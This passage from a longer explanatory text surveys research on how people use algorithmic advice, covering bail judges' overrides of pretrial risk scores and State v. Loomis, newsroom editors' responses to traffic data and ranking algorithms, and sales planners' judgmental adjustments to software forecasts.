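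The comparison with the PSA alone gives only a range, but the range is narrow enough to show that the PSA alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail. Which system is preferable depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with wrongly releasing someone. For missed court dates, the judge alone was clearly better if an unnecessary bail decision counted at least 1.63 times as much as a wrong release. For violent crime, the judge alone was clearly better if it counted at least 0.35 times as much. No weight tested, from 0.01 to 100, clearly favoured the PSA alone.

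This is weaker evidence against the PSA's scores than it first appears. In the cases where judges didn't see the printout, Dane County's local framework recommended bail 36.5% of the time, but judges imposed it only 25.2% of the time. A more lenient local rule applied to the same scores might have done better. The definition of a correct decision also doesn't account for whether bail changes what defendants do. If about 95% of them behave the same way with or without bail, most bail decisions counted as correct don't prevent anything.

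Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a language model from 2024, to decide the cases from the PSA's inputs. It was harsher and less accurate than the judges. The model had neither the police officer's account nor anything the lawyers said, and it is far less capable than late-2026 models, so the result is little evidence of what a current system could do with the full file.

Finally, they looked for the best rule for when to show judges the PSA. For new crime, the best rule was to show it only when the risk scores were fairly high and the tool also flagged violence. This rule would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point.

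### Which judges override well

Dane County's results are averages across decisions, which can hide differences between judges. Angelova and colleagues studied a mid-Atlantic city with 62 judges and 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, enough to compare the judges. The way the court assigned judges to shifts made it nearly random which judge a defendant got.

The researchers first had to separate judges' skill from their leniency. A judge who releases 90% of defendants will probably see more missed court dates than one who releases 70%, even if both are equally good at judging risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again.

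Some of those low-scoring people had stayed in jail, so their outcomes were missing. Because cases were assigned nearly at random, the judges saw similar groups of defendants. Some judges released almost everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among the people they released was close to the rate for the whole low-scoring group. To estimate that rate, the researchers drew a line through the results of all the judges and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

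An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The standard errors are about 6 percentage points for the 90% estimate and 14 for the 69% estimate, but the overall findings were similar under several other methods of extrapolation.

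The judges chose whom to detain so badly that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to an estimated 14.7%. Total misconduct would still have risen, from about 13 cases per 100 defendants with 83% released to almost 15 with everyone released.

Skill at overriding the algorithm was fairly stable. Judges whose predicted misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the first half of their cases were, on average, 0.69 points above it in the second half. Skill was not significantly related to experience, gender, race, party or having a law degree, and better judges did not override less often. The only background that mattered was police work, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

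The two groups also used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. The researchers modeled each group's decisions from those inputs and calculated how well the judges would have done if they had always followed their usual pattern. Both groups would have done about equally well, slightly worse than the algorithm. In their actual decisions, the better judges did better than their pattern and the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the difference between the groups came from how they departed from those patterns in individual cases.

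Weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither factor predicted misconduct well. These judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail. Better judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol treatment. In a survey, weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

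Part of this may come from the treatment and supervision these judges order rather than from skill at prediction. If those measures keep people out of trouble, a judge who orders them will have a lower misconduct rate among released defendants, even without choosing better whom to release. The comparison treats every release as the same decision, so this effect would look like better prediction. These judges would still be worth learning from, but the lesson would be about what to do for defendants after release.

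The city's algorithm beat most judges and Dane County's tool did not, partly because the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as the judge did, which tests only how well it ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's recommendations at the level of strictness the county had chosen. Dane County's judges also had a better chance of improving on a formula because they heard from lawyers, while the city's judges had little beyond the report.

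### Why judges override

Racial bias explains some overrides. Albright's findings in Kentucky are the clearest evidence, since judges drew different conclusions from the same label for Black and white defendants. But bias alone would not explain why judges also overrode the advice so often for white defendants. Following an algorithm also doesn't always reduce disparities. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm would have among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Judges who predicted misconduct more accurately also tended to produce smaller gaps.

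The usual justification for allowing overrides is that judges have private information, meaning facts the algorithm lacks. This information clearly helps some judges, but it made most judges' decisions in that city worse. Having relevant information outside the score is therefore not enough to justify an override.

Judges have a political reason to be harsher than the evidence warrants. The public may blame a judge if a released defendant commits a serious crime, but it doesn't hear about detained defendants who would have stayed out of trouble. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes, since a judge who followed it could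 deflect some of the blame. A score without a recommendation would offer less protection.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain. Their compliance returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed, so the increase was not a sign of greater trust in the algorithm.

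Vivid cases had a similar effect. In their earlier study, Angelova and colleagues examined judges who had just heard the case of someone arrested for a violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Usually, a different judge had released the violent defendant. The drop could come from fear of blame or from a fresh memory of the case, and the study cannot fully separate the two.

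Some judges depart from a score because they have goals other than minimizing risk. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's sentencing judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, although youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. Many people think the young are less to blame. A judge who acts on that belief is making a choice about punishment, so it would be a mistake to count the override as a prediction error.

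This explanation fits sentencing much better than bail. A sentence may reflect blame, deterrence and rehabilitation, but the mid-Atlantic city's bail judges could legally consider only misconduct before trial. Angelova and colleagues checked whether the weaker judges were pursuing a narrower goal, such as preventing violent crime, and found that most still did worse than the algorithm. Judges may have had other aims that the data did not capture, but they could not legally act on them.

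The appropriate response to overrides depends on why judges make them. If judges fear blame, an explicit recommendation may help. If their overrides add noise, feedback or limits on overrides might be better. If the overrides reflect a legitimate aim, as in Virginia, the tool or its recommendation may need to change. Kentucky tried removing the judge from some decisions. From 2013 to 2017, it automatically released people with low risk scores who had been arrested for certain misdemeanours (Albright, 2025). This prevented overrides made out of caution, but it also meant that nobody could catch an unusual case at that stage.

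### State v. Loomis

The leading American case on risk scores at sentencing began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Eric Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing file included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, which rated him as high risk. The judge mentioned this rating when refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

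Loomis argued that the sentence violated due process. He said he could not properly challenge the score because the company treated the way COMPAS weighed its inputs as a trade secret. He also objected that the tool used data about groups, despite a defendant's right to an individualized sentence, and that it took gender into account. The developer still publishes little about how COMPAS works, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest a fairly simple additive formula.

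In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited what judges may do with a score. They may consider it when deciding, for example, whether someone could safely serve a sentence in the community, but they may not use it to determine whether the person goes to prison or for how long. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must carry warnings, including that the formula is secret and that some studies have raised concerns about how it classifies minority offenders.

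Green and Chen object that the court assumed judges can use a score in this limited way. It had no evidence that a warning would keep the score's influence within those limits, or that judges could tell how much the score had influenced them. Participants in Green and Chen's experiments gave more weight to risk after seeing a score, apparently without noticing.

The field evidence supports part of the court's position. Judges in Kentucky, Utah and the mid-Atlantic city rejected a great deal of advice, so there is little sign that judges routinely defer to scores. But requiring judges to give independent reasons is a poor safeguard. A borderline case has respectable reasons for either outcome, so a judge swayed by a recommendation can honestly list the reasons on that side, and the written decision will look the same as one made without it. The judge who sentenced Loomis later said that the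 sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. That may be true, but an appeal court cannot check it from one case. Checking it would require comparing many similar cases, some with a score and some without, and courts do not normally collect that evidence when reviewing a sentence.

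## How web journalists use audience data and ranking algorithms

The editor of a news homepage decides many times a day which articles to show, in what order, under which headlines and for how long. An editor who moves an article up the page can see within half an hour how many more people have opened it, while a bail judge may wait months to learn what a released defendant did. But the audience data only measure clicks and reading times, and editors also want people to read about things that matter.

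### What reaches the editor

The most familiar tool is the live traffic display. Programs such as Chartbeat show how many people visit each article, how long they spend on it on average, and how often they like or share it (Stanford News, *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice*).

In a headline test, software shows different readers different headlines for the same article, then uses their clicks and reading behaviour to pick the winner. According to Chartbeat's *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement*, its testing tool has also used generative AI since 2024 to suggest headlines meant to attract more clicks.

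Other software predicts which stories will be popular. *Empowering Editors*, by Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, describes an algorithm at VG, a national newspaper in Norway, that ranks subscriber-only articles by how likely they are to persuade someone to subscribe and adjusts the ranking to each reader's interests. The New York Times uses an algorithm to order stories on parts of its homepage. Nieman Lab reports that the ranking can take into account how important editors think each story is, and that editors can pin a story to the top regardless of its ranking.

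Traffic figures have no effect until an editor acts on them, whereas the Times ranking runs automatically, with editors supervising it and able to intervene. A headline test is advisory only if someone has to approve the winning headline.

### Whether traffic figures count as advice

Traffic figures measure what readers have done and don't include recommendations. Editors can use the same figure to support opposite choices. *Up or Out?* (Riemann and Ehrlich, 2025) cites research in which popular articles stayed in prominent places longer, and other research in which editors took popular articles down because enough people had already read them.

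Traffic figures, like a bare risk score, come without a recommendation. But a risk score estimates something about the case the judge has to decide, while traffic figures describe the past and partly reflect the editor's own earlier choices, such as where to place a story. Ten thousand readers may be a poor result for the top story, while three thousand may be excellent for one at the bottom of the page.

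Green and Chen's framework requires only that an algorithm inform a person's decision, so live traffic figures narrowly qualify. Their influence formula is harder to apply because it requires the algorithm's figure to be on the same scale as the person's judgment. Traffic is counted in readers, while editors choose an article's position on the homepage. Researchers can still compare what journalists do with and without the figures. Traffic data also become more like advice once software adds a benchmark. Most editors would take a red light for "below average" as a reason to demote the article, even though it is not an instruction.

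### Decoupling in newsrooms and courts

Angèle Christin observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015, and from 2015 she gathered information on three criminal courts in the United States and one in France. Her interviewees included reporters, editors, judges, defence lawyers and probation officers.

*Algorithms in practice* (Christin, 2017) found decoupling in both newsrooms and courts, meaning a gap between how an organisation says its staff use an algorithm and how they actually use it. Newsroom managers had traffic software installed on every employee's computer and encouraged writers to follow their numbers, but some writers never looked at them. Supporters of risk assessment hoped that courts would use risk scores to identify and release low-risk defendants, but many judges and prosecutors did not use the scores. Managers and executives still described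 their organisations as modern and data-driven.

Christin identified several ways in which staff limited an algorithm's effect on their work, including foot-dragging, gaming and open critique.

Foot-dragging means using a tool as little as possible without formally refusing it. Stanford News quotes a writer who had access to traffic figures but avoided them because they were "kind of stressful". In courts, it can mean leaving a score unread. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new risk tool for sentencing.

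Gaming a metric means producing the desired number without doing what the number is supposed to measure. Hypothetically, a writer with a traffic target could split one article into ten pages so that each reader counts ten times. A probation officer who wants a defendant released could likewise lower the risk score by recording occasional work as a steady job.

Open critique means challenging the tool itself. A former prosecutor told Christin that the output "is only as good as the input" and that the input was controversial. The Pennsylvania judges called their tool "useless" and "boring". Journalists more often question whether clicks measure good journalism. In a 2023 survey by Riemann and Ehrlich, 412 German-speaking journalists considered audience data important (3.96 on a five-point scale) but mostly disagreed that it supported traditional journalistic values (2.06).

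Newsrooms and courts wanted the tools for different reasons, and their staff disliked different things about them. Most American news sites earn advertising money from page views (Stanford News, 2018), so a writer who ignores traffic is ignoring part of the employer's income. The writer who avoided the traffic figures did not doubt their accuracy. Courts often introduced risk assessments because of concern about racial bias, and their employees questioned the reliability of tools made by for-profit companies.

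*Ghosting the Machine* links the resistance in Pennsylvania to how the courts were organised, and argues that distrust of the tool and anxiety about automation cannot account for it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* found that judges in four large American courts did use risk scores, but strategically, to manage competing pressures. Such a court can truthfully report that its judges use the tool, although that use may have little to do with predicting risk.

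### The same figures in New York and Paris

Christin's book *Metrics at Work* (2020) compares two similar news sites, one in New York and one in Paris, which she calls The Notebook and La Place. They had similar data, and financial trouble after 2008 pushed both towards judging articles by clicks. The two newsrooms responded differently, according to Møller Hartley's (2020) review of the book.

In New York, traffic figures were used mainly by editors and managers. Journalists distanced themselves from the figures because they considered commercial success outside their job, according to a review on the LSE USAPP blog (2021). French journalists were more ambivalent, partly because they saw traffic as a sign of how relevant their work was to the public. Low traffic could therefore trouble journalists more in Paris, where they might take it as a sign that an article had failed to serve readers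 as citizens as well as failed to make money.

The New York newsroom had a clear hierarchy, and its staff saw readers as market segments that were largely irrelevant to the writing. The Paris newsroom was more flexible and its work messier, and its staff saw readers as both customers and citizens. Møller Hartley adds that metrics reinforced a division between fast and slow journalism, visible in job titles, the office layout and the website. Metrics therefore changed news production differently in the two newsrooms. It is less certain how far they led to different articles, and Møller Hartley criticises the book for leaving that question open.

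### Experiments with traffic signals

In *Beaten by Chartbeat?*, Lamot and Van Aelst (2019) tested how strongly traffic figures affect journalists' judgment by asking 136 Belgian political journalists to arrange five headlines on an imaginary homepage. The researchers varied one headline, which reported good or bad news about either youth unemployment or a television show. Some journalists saw that this headline's traffic was rising, some saw that it was falling, and some saw no traffic data.

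The television story's average placement was 2.52 with rising traffic, 1.64 with no data and 1.38 with falling traffic, on a scale where 5 is the most prominent position. The unemployment story's placement hardly changed. Whether a story was hard or soft news had a much larger effect than its traffic. There was no detectable difference in response between journalists who rarely saw audience data at work and those who saw it often. But each of the 12 versions had only about 11 participants, and each type of news was represented by a single subject, so the contrast between hard and soft news is tentative.

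In a larger experiment, Riemann and Ehrlich showed their 412 journalists a homepage and asked whether they would remove one article. The article had three versions, all about coffee: a café named after Vladimir Putin (politics), the decline of Italian espresso bars (culture) or the convenience of coffee capsules (service). A traffic light showed how well the article was performing. The table gives the journalists' average wish to remove the article, on a scale from 1 to 5.

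| | No data | Red (below average) | Yellow (average) | Green (above average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 2.77 | 2.96 | 2.81 | 2.13 |
| Culture | 2.85 | 2.97 | 2.62 | 2.55 |
| Service | 2.91 | 3.69 | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| All articles | 2.85 | 3.19 | 2.88 | 2.62 |

Overall, compared with seeing no data, journalists were significantly more willing to remove the article when they saw a red light, while a green light had no clear effect. The effect of the lights did not differ significantly between article subjects. This gives little support to the idea that audience data influences journalists less when the news is political, although they were less willing overall to remove politics and culture articles than service articles.

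### What observation and experiments miss

Both experiments showed participants the figures, so neither could detect foot-dragging. The writer who avoided the traffic software might have responded to a red light in a survey, but the figures would not directly influence that writer's daily work.

Gaming is even harder to detect from influence scores. Suppose a probation officer thinks a defendant has a 30% risk and adjusts the form until the tool also gives 30%. A researcher who sees only the records could mistake this agreement for deference, while someone watching the officer fill in the form would see the adjustments.

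An ethnography of Chartbeat, Gawker Media and The New York Times, published in the Columbia Journalism Review, found that dashboards have important emotional effects. The Tow Center's *Chartbeat and the Making of Web Analytics* describes how Chartbeat tries to soften bad news and show respect for journalists' judgment, because it needs them to like the product. *Doing “Well” or Doing “Good”*, based on visits to a large metropolitan newspaper in 2013 and 2016, found that the newspaper had adopted metrics less universally than its staff had expected.

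An editor at a local outlet told Riemann and Ehrlich in an interview that a new article usually gets an hour at most to attract readers before staff react. Other journalists said they sometimes take down an article that draws few readers and republish it later in the day. Editors often disregard audience figures during major events such as elections. In some newsrooms, software places and removes articles automatically, leaving editors little room to intervene.

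An observer cannot see the homepage an editor would have made without the figures, and journalists may not know how much the numbers sway them. The journalists in the coffee experiment rated audience data only 2.49 out of 5 as a guide to choosing news, yet the traffic light changed their answers, so an experiment can detect an influence that people would sincerely deny. Observation is better for finding out whether a tool is part of the work at all, and experiments are better for measuring its effect when it is.

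### An editor's selection against an algorithm's

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports a field experiment run at a large German news site from December 2017 to May 2018. Each time someone visited the homepage, the site randomly showed one of two versions. In one, an editor had chosen the order of all the articles. In the other, the top three stayed the same, but an algorithm could replace the fourth with the article it predicted that reader was most likely to open. The algorithm selected from about 80 articles that editors had already put on the homepage.

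In a simple comparison, the fourth article got 1.1% fewer clicks when the algorithm chose it than when the editor did. After the researchers adjusted for each reader's usual habits, the algorithm's choice got about 4% more. The result depended mainly on how much data the algorithm had on the reader. The editor did better for people with up to three recorded visits, and the algorithm began to do better at around five. At 50 visits, the algorithm's choice got 18.5% more clicks, and more data added little after that.

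For one week, a coding error stopped the algorithm from receiving new information about readers, and its results fell below the editor's. The algorithm also did worse on days with surprising news. The editor was better at guessing what most people would want to read, especially when events were unusual, while the algorithm could give regular readers different articles. A later version of the study estimated that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%.

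This is evidence for dividing the work between editors and algorithms, but not for giving editors algorithmic advice, because the editor never saw the algorithm's choice. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether editors would have accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones. It also compared the two by clicks, which the algorithm was designed to maximise. Although the site's editors also watched traffic closely, an editor who rightly put an important but dull story fourth would have scored worse on this measure.

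VG divides the work in a similar way. In logs from June 2023, Klimashevskaia and colleagues found that readers opened about 3% of the subscriber-only articles the algorithm showed them and 2% of those the editors had chosen. The algorithm selected many more different articles, with a similar mix of topics. The comparison was not randomised, and editors could pick first, with the algorithm unable to repeat their choices.

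*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long randomised test at Aftenposten, another Norwegian newspaper, in which a personalised algorithm contributed 20% of each article's ranking score. Readers clicked more, scrolled less and read a wider variety of articles. In the German experiment, personalisation narrowed the range of subjects that individual readers clicked on, and the effect grew with repeated visits. The two studies measured variety differently, and a reader can open more articles while covering fewer subjects. The algorithms and the amount of control they had also differed, so neither result establishes the general effect of personalisation.

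Editors and algorithms can select different kinds of news, a difference that clicks and variety do not capture. *Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2019) compared two sections of the Apple News app over two months. The stories that editors chose included more policy and international news and came from more diverse sources, while those that an algorithm chose included more about celebrities and entertainment.

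### Editors and AI suggestions

Language models can now suggest headlines, story ideas and whole drafts. A survey of British journalists, reported by Digital Content Next, found that 16% used AI at least monthly to generate ideas or draft headlines. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, lists the Associated Press, The New York Times and The Washington Post among the organisations that use AI to help with headlines. There is much less evidence on how often editors accept the suggestions.

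The closest evidence on behaviour comes from a related task, turning written articles into short videos. Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, followed five student journalists for 14 weeks as they did this. An AI tool proposed characters, a premise and a script, which the students could accept, edit or regenerate. They used it for 20 of their 26 videos and said they usually rewrote about half of the script. But they often accepted poor suggestions, such as meaningless phrases and overly cheerful language, and so did two professional television journalists in a separate test. The researchers think this was because the journalists were new to making such videos and treated the AI as an expert. In weekly meetings, an editor who had not written the scripts caught many of the problems. The students also added more of their own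 ideas over time.

Researchers can learn things from journalists' chatbot records that they would not learn from a newsroom's AI policy. In *Breaking News*, Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024) matched chatbot conversations from two news agencies to articles published online. They found that journalists had given the chatbot other agencies' articles and confidential correspondence with sources, and asked it to write articles from this material.

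Some publishers have moved homepage placement from editors to algorithms. The Norwegian publisher Amedia reports in an award entry, INMA's *Trusting the Machine* (2026), that dividing its lists of top stories by reader group raised clicks on each item by 70–80%. Amedia had reason to choose its best figures for the entry, and they do not show whether its editors would have agreed with the placements. The Reuters Institute's *Personalised news* describes a Danish newsroom where editors and journalists worried about losing control and struggled to build their news values into a personalisation algorithm, and the project eventually failed.

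Story leads are harder to supervise than headlines because an editor can remove weak leads from an algorithm's list but can't recover good ones it left out. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) tested a system that used OpenAI's o3 model to screen possible stories about AI in newsrooms. Only half of the leads the system rated highly were also rated highly by a human, and it missed half of the human's top choices. A run took about 12 minutes and cost 15 cents, so a newsroom could afford to have the system pass along many more leads and let journalists do more of the sorting. Journalists would also need to do more research before writing, because the system's summaries often lacked named sources and concrete cases.

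In *NewsHomepages* (2025), researchers trained models on how news sites arrange their homepages and used the models to find newsworthy policies from San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Of the journalists who saw the results, 81% were impressed and would consider using such a system. The researchers did not test which leads the journalists would pursue, so this enthusiasm does not show that they would use the system well. A Dutch journalist interviewed for *On Controlled Change* (2025) asked ChatGPT for story ideas about the anniversary of the war in Ukraine and received ten. Not all were helpful, but they helped the journalist refine their own ideas, a benefit that counting accepted suggestions would not measure.

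*How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (Yu, Chi and colleagues, November 2026) reports interviews with 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. The interviewees expected personalised news to narrow what audiences see, but when their own AI tools offered a limited range of sources, they mostly saw a technical problem that better prompts or models would fix. Yu and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act exempts AI-generated text on matters of public interest from its disclosure rule if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An editor can meet the review condition by carefully checking every sentence and still not know which sources the software left out.

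## How forecasters adjust algorithmic forecasts

Forecasting is one of the better settings for studying what people do with an algorithm's advice, because they usually find out whether their changes improved it. A sales planner who changes a software forecast can usually compare both figures with actual sales at the end of the week, whereas an editor who rejects a suggested headline rarely learns how many people would have clicked on it.

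### From the software's figure to the final one

A supermarket chain's software forecasts demand overnight for each product in each shop, using past sales, prices and the time of year. In the morning, a planner scans the forecasts and changes a few, perhaps because she knows about a promotion that nobody entered into the system or a street festival outside one of the shops. These changes are called judgmental adjustments. The chain then orders stock to match the final figures. If it orders some products without anyone checking their forecasts, those decisions are automated, and the software's forecasts are advice only for the products that need her approval.

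A week after a planner adjusts a sales forecast, a retail chain can compare both the software's forecast and the planner's with actual sales. If the software forecast 100 units, the planner raised this to 110 and the chain sold 116, the adjustment cut the error from 16 units to 6. A court cannot make this comparison for a defendant it has detained, because it cannot observe what the defendant would have done if released.

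An adjustment in the right direction improves a forecast unless it is at least twice as large as needed. If the software forecasts 100 and the shop sells 110, any adjusted forecast between 100 and 120 is closer to actual sales than the original. A planner who chose the direction by coin toss would therefore improve about half of the forecasts at best.

Sales records understate demand when a product sells out. If a shop stocks 105 units and customers want 120, the record shows 105, and a planner who correctly forecast 120 appears to have forecast too high. The records also don't contain what the planner would have forecast without seeing the software's figure, so researchers need experiments to find that out.

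### Thirty million grocery forecasts

*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) is the largest study of how forecasters adjust algorithmic forecasts. It covers about 30 million forecasts at a grocery retailer. Planners changed about 5% of them, and about half of the changes made the forecast more accurate.

The share of changes that helped is unimpressive compared with a coin toss, but it doesn't measure how much each change helped or hurt. If the helpful changes each removed 12 units of error and the harmful ones each added 4, the planners would have reduced the total error. Large upward changes were common and often wrong, while large downward changes were rarer and generally more accurate.

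Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues had found a similar imbalance in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), using more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Adjustments improved average accuracy at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

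The pattern for small changes makes sense if planners make large changes when they have real news and small ones when they don't. Some of the upward bias, which looks like optimism, may be deliberate. Running out of stock is more embarrassing than having too much, so some planners may be adding a safety margin to a number that is supposed to be a plain prediction. A company could find out by asking planners for the forecast and the margin separately.

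### Letting people change the forecast a little

Even if half of all adjustments do harm, forbidding them may lead people to refuse to use the software at all, especially once they have seen it make mistakes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey cite a survey of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom did not use algorithms or gave them too little weight. Their own experiments tested whether people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily when they can modify its forecasts.

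In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a maths test. They saw the same nine facts about each student that a statistical model used. The experimenters told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. If they chose the model's, some could not change the forecasts, some could change ten of the 20 by any amount, and some could change all 20 by up to 10 percentiles.

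Two online experiments followed. In one, 1,040 people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. In the other, 816 people did the student task with tighter and tighter limits on changes. The table gives the share who chose the model.

| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Students, laboratory | Airline passengers, online | Students, online |
|---|---|---|---|
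| None | 32% | 47% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% | 77% | |
| All, by up to 10 places | 76% | | 71% |
| All, by up to 5 places | | 75% | 71% |
| All, by up to 2 places | | | 68% |

The model was nearly as popular when people could adjust a student's forecast by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust it by up to 10. On average, people with the 10-percentile limit moved the forecasts by only about 5, and those with the 2-percentile limit moved them by only 1.33.

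In both student experiments, people who could modify the model's forecasts also made smaller errors. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to more people choosing the model, not to people improving its forecasts. The airline experiment suggests that limiting the size of changes works better than limiting their number. People who could change ten forecasts by any amount chose the model just as often as those with a limit of five ranks, but they moved its figures more than twice as far and were no more accurate than people who could not change anything.

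In a fourth experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how they had done, and chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process, kept their confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, and were more willing to go on using it. Over both rounds, limiting adjustments to 10 percentiles produced better forecasts than allowing unlimited adjustments.

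These participants saw exactly the facts that the model used, so they had almost nothing to add. Under those conditions, letting people adjust forecasts slightly gets them to accept a better forecaster with little loss of accuracy. A limit of 5 units would work poorly for the supermarket planner, because it would stop her from fully correcting a forecast that is 20 units too low, and large adjustments helped most in the supply-chain data.

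The finding that two percentiles are enough is also uncomfortable. Critics of human oversight worry about false comfort of this kind, where a caseworker or judge with almost no power over an outcome might still feel that they had a real say in it.

### Naive advice weighting

Planners can do badly even when they know something useful and are free to use it. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 units next week. The planner knows that a promotion missing from the software's data will sell an extra 20 units. Her own forecast, including the promotion, is 110.

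Suppose a forecaster predicts sales of 110 units, with 90 from ordinary sales and 20 from a promotion. Her software, which doesn't account for the promotion, predicts 100. If the software is better than she is at estimating ordinary sales, she should add her 20 to its 100 and submit 120. Many people would instead average the two forecasts and submit 105. That average includes 95 units of ordinary sales, which keeps half of her error, and only 10 from the promotion, which discards half of what she knows about it.

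The right answer is higher than both forecasts, which probably feels wrong to someone who expects the truth to lie between two opinions. Averaging makes sense when two forecasters have looked at the same evidence, because some of their errors cancel out, but it goes wrong when one of them knows about an event that the other has left out.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call the mistake "naive advice weighting" in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. Their hypothesis is that people take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and use the same weight every time, whether or not they know something that the algorithm doesn't. The harm becomes clearer with an ordinary week added to the example:

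| | Promotion week | Ordinary week |
|---|---|---|
| Software's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Planner's own forecast | 110 | 90 |
| Average of the two | 105 | 95 |
| Software's forecast plus what she knows | 120 | 100 |
| Actual sales | 120 | 100 |

A forecaster who gives equal weight to the software's forecast and her own is 15 units too low in the promotion week and 5 units too low in the ordinary week. The first error comes from relying too much on the software when she has news, and the second from relying on it too little when she has none.

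She can reduce her total error only by treating promotion weeks and ordinary weeks differently. If she gives the software the same weight w in both, her error is 10 + 10w in the promotion week and 10 − 10w in the ordinary week, so the total is always 20. If a manager tells her to trust the software more, her error falls in ordinary weeks and rises by the same amount in promotion weeks.

In an online experiment, participants forecast demand for 20 products while they could see an algorithm's predictions. Balakrishnan and co-authors found the expected bias and estimated that it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

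The example also shows a limit of the influence formula. A planner who averages has an influence of (105 − 110) / (100 − 110) = 0.5. One who correctly submits 120 has an influence of (120 − 110) / (100 − 110) = −1. A researcher looking only at this number would conclude that she reacted against the advice, although she used it correctly.

### Asking for what the planner knows

As one remedy, *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes that companies stop asking people for a complete forecast and instead ask how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that the person has and the algorithm does not use. The paper calls this amount a "private information adjustment". In the example, the adjustment is 20, which the company adds to the software's forecast of 100.

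The paper proves, in simplified models, that this question leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgments contain random error. Suppose the planner estimates ordinary sales from the same sales history on two days, and gets 90 units on Monday and 105 on Tuesday. She expects the promotion to add 20, so her complete forecast is 110 on Monday and 125 on Tuesday. The company can't tell how much of the difference from the software's figure comes from the promotion and how much from her mood. If it asks only about the promotion, she answers 20 on both days. A constant error would do less damage, because a company that knew she was always 10 units too low could add 10.

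But she has to know what the software has left out. If someone entered the promotion into the system, the forecast of 100 already includes it, and adding 20 counts it twice. Participants in Green and Chen's bail experiments made a similar mistake when they raised a risk score because of convictions that the score already reflected.

Telling people which facts the algorithm uses should help with this. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong did so without revealing how the algorithm worked, and prediction error fell by 25%. In a third, they encouraged people to depart from the algorithm only because of private information, instead of averaging its forecasts with their own, and error fell by 34%. Green and Chen's participants gained little from explanations, but a planner may notice what is missing from a list of the algorithm's inputs.

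A company can also use a model to set how much weight the planner's judgment gets. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* points out that human forecasts can improve an algorithm's predictions when used as an input, even if they are less accurate than the algorithm's own. Suppose that over a year, sales rose by an average of 12 whenever the planner predicted an extra 20. The model would learn to add 60% of whatever she enters. This is a human-in-the-loop system in Green and Chen's sense, because the computer produces the final figure.

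The arrangement needs a long record of adjustments and a planner whose habits don't change, but it may change those habits. Once she notices that the system turns her 20 into 12, she can enter 33 to get about 20. The model then has to learn her new habit, and her entries no longer record her honest opinions.

### Forecasting events

A question such as whether two countries will sign a treaty before June has no equivalent of a sales history to forecast from. Forecasters answer with a probability, which researchers usually score with the squared-error rule. A good study needs many questions because a single outcome is weak evidence of how accurate a forecaster is.

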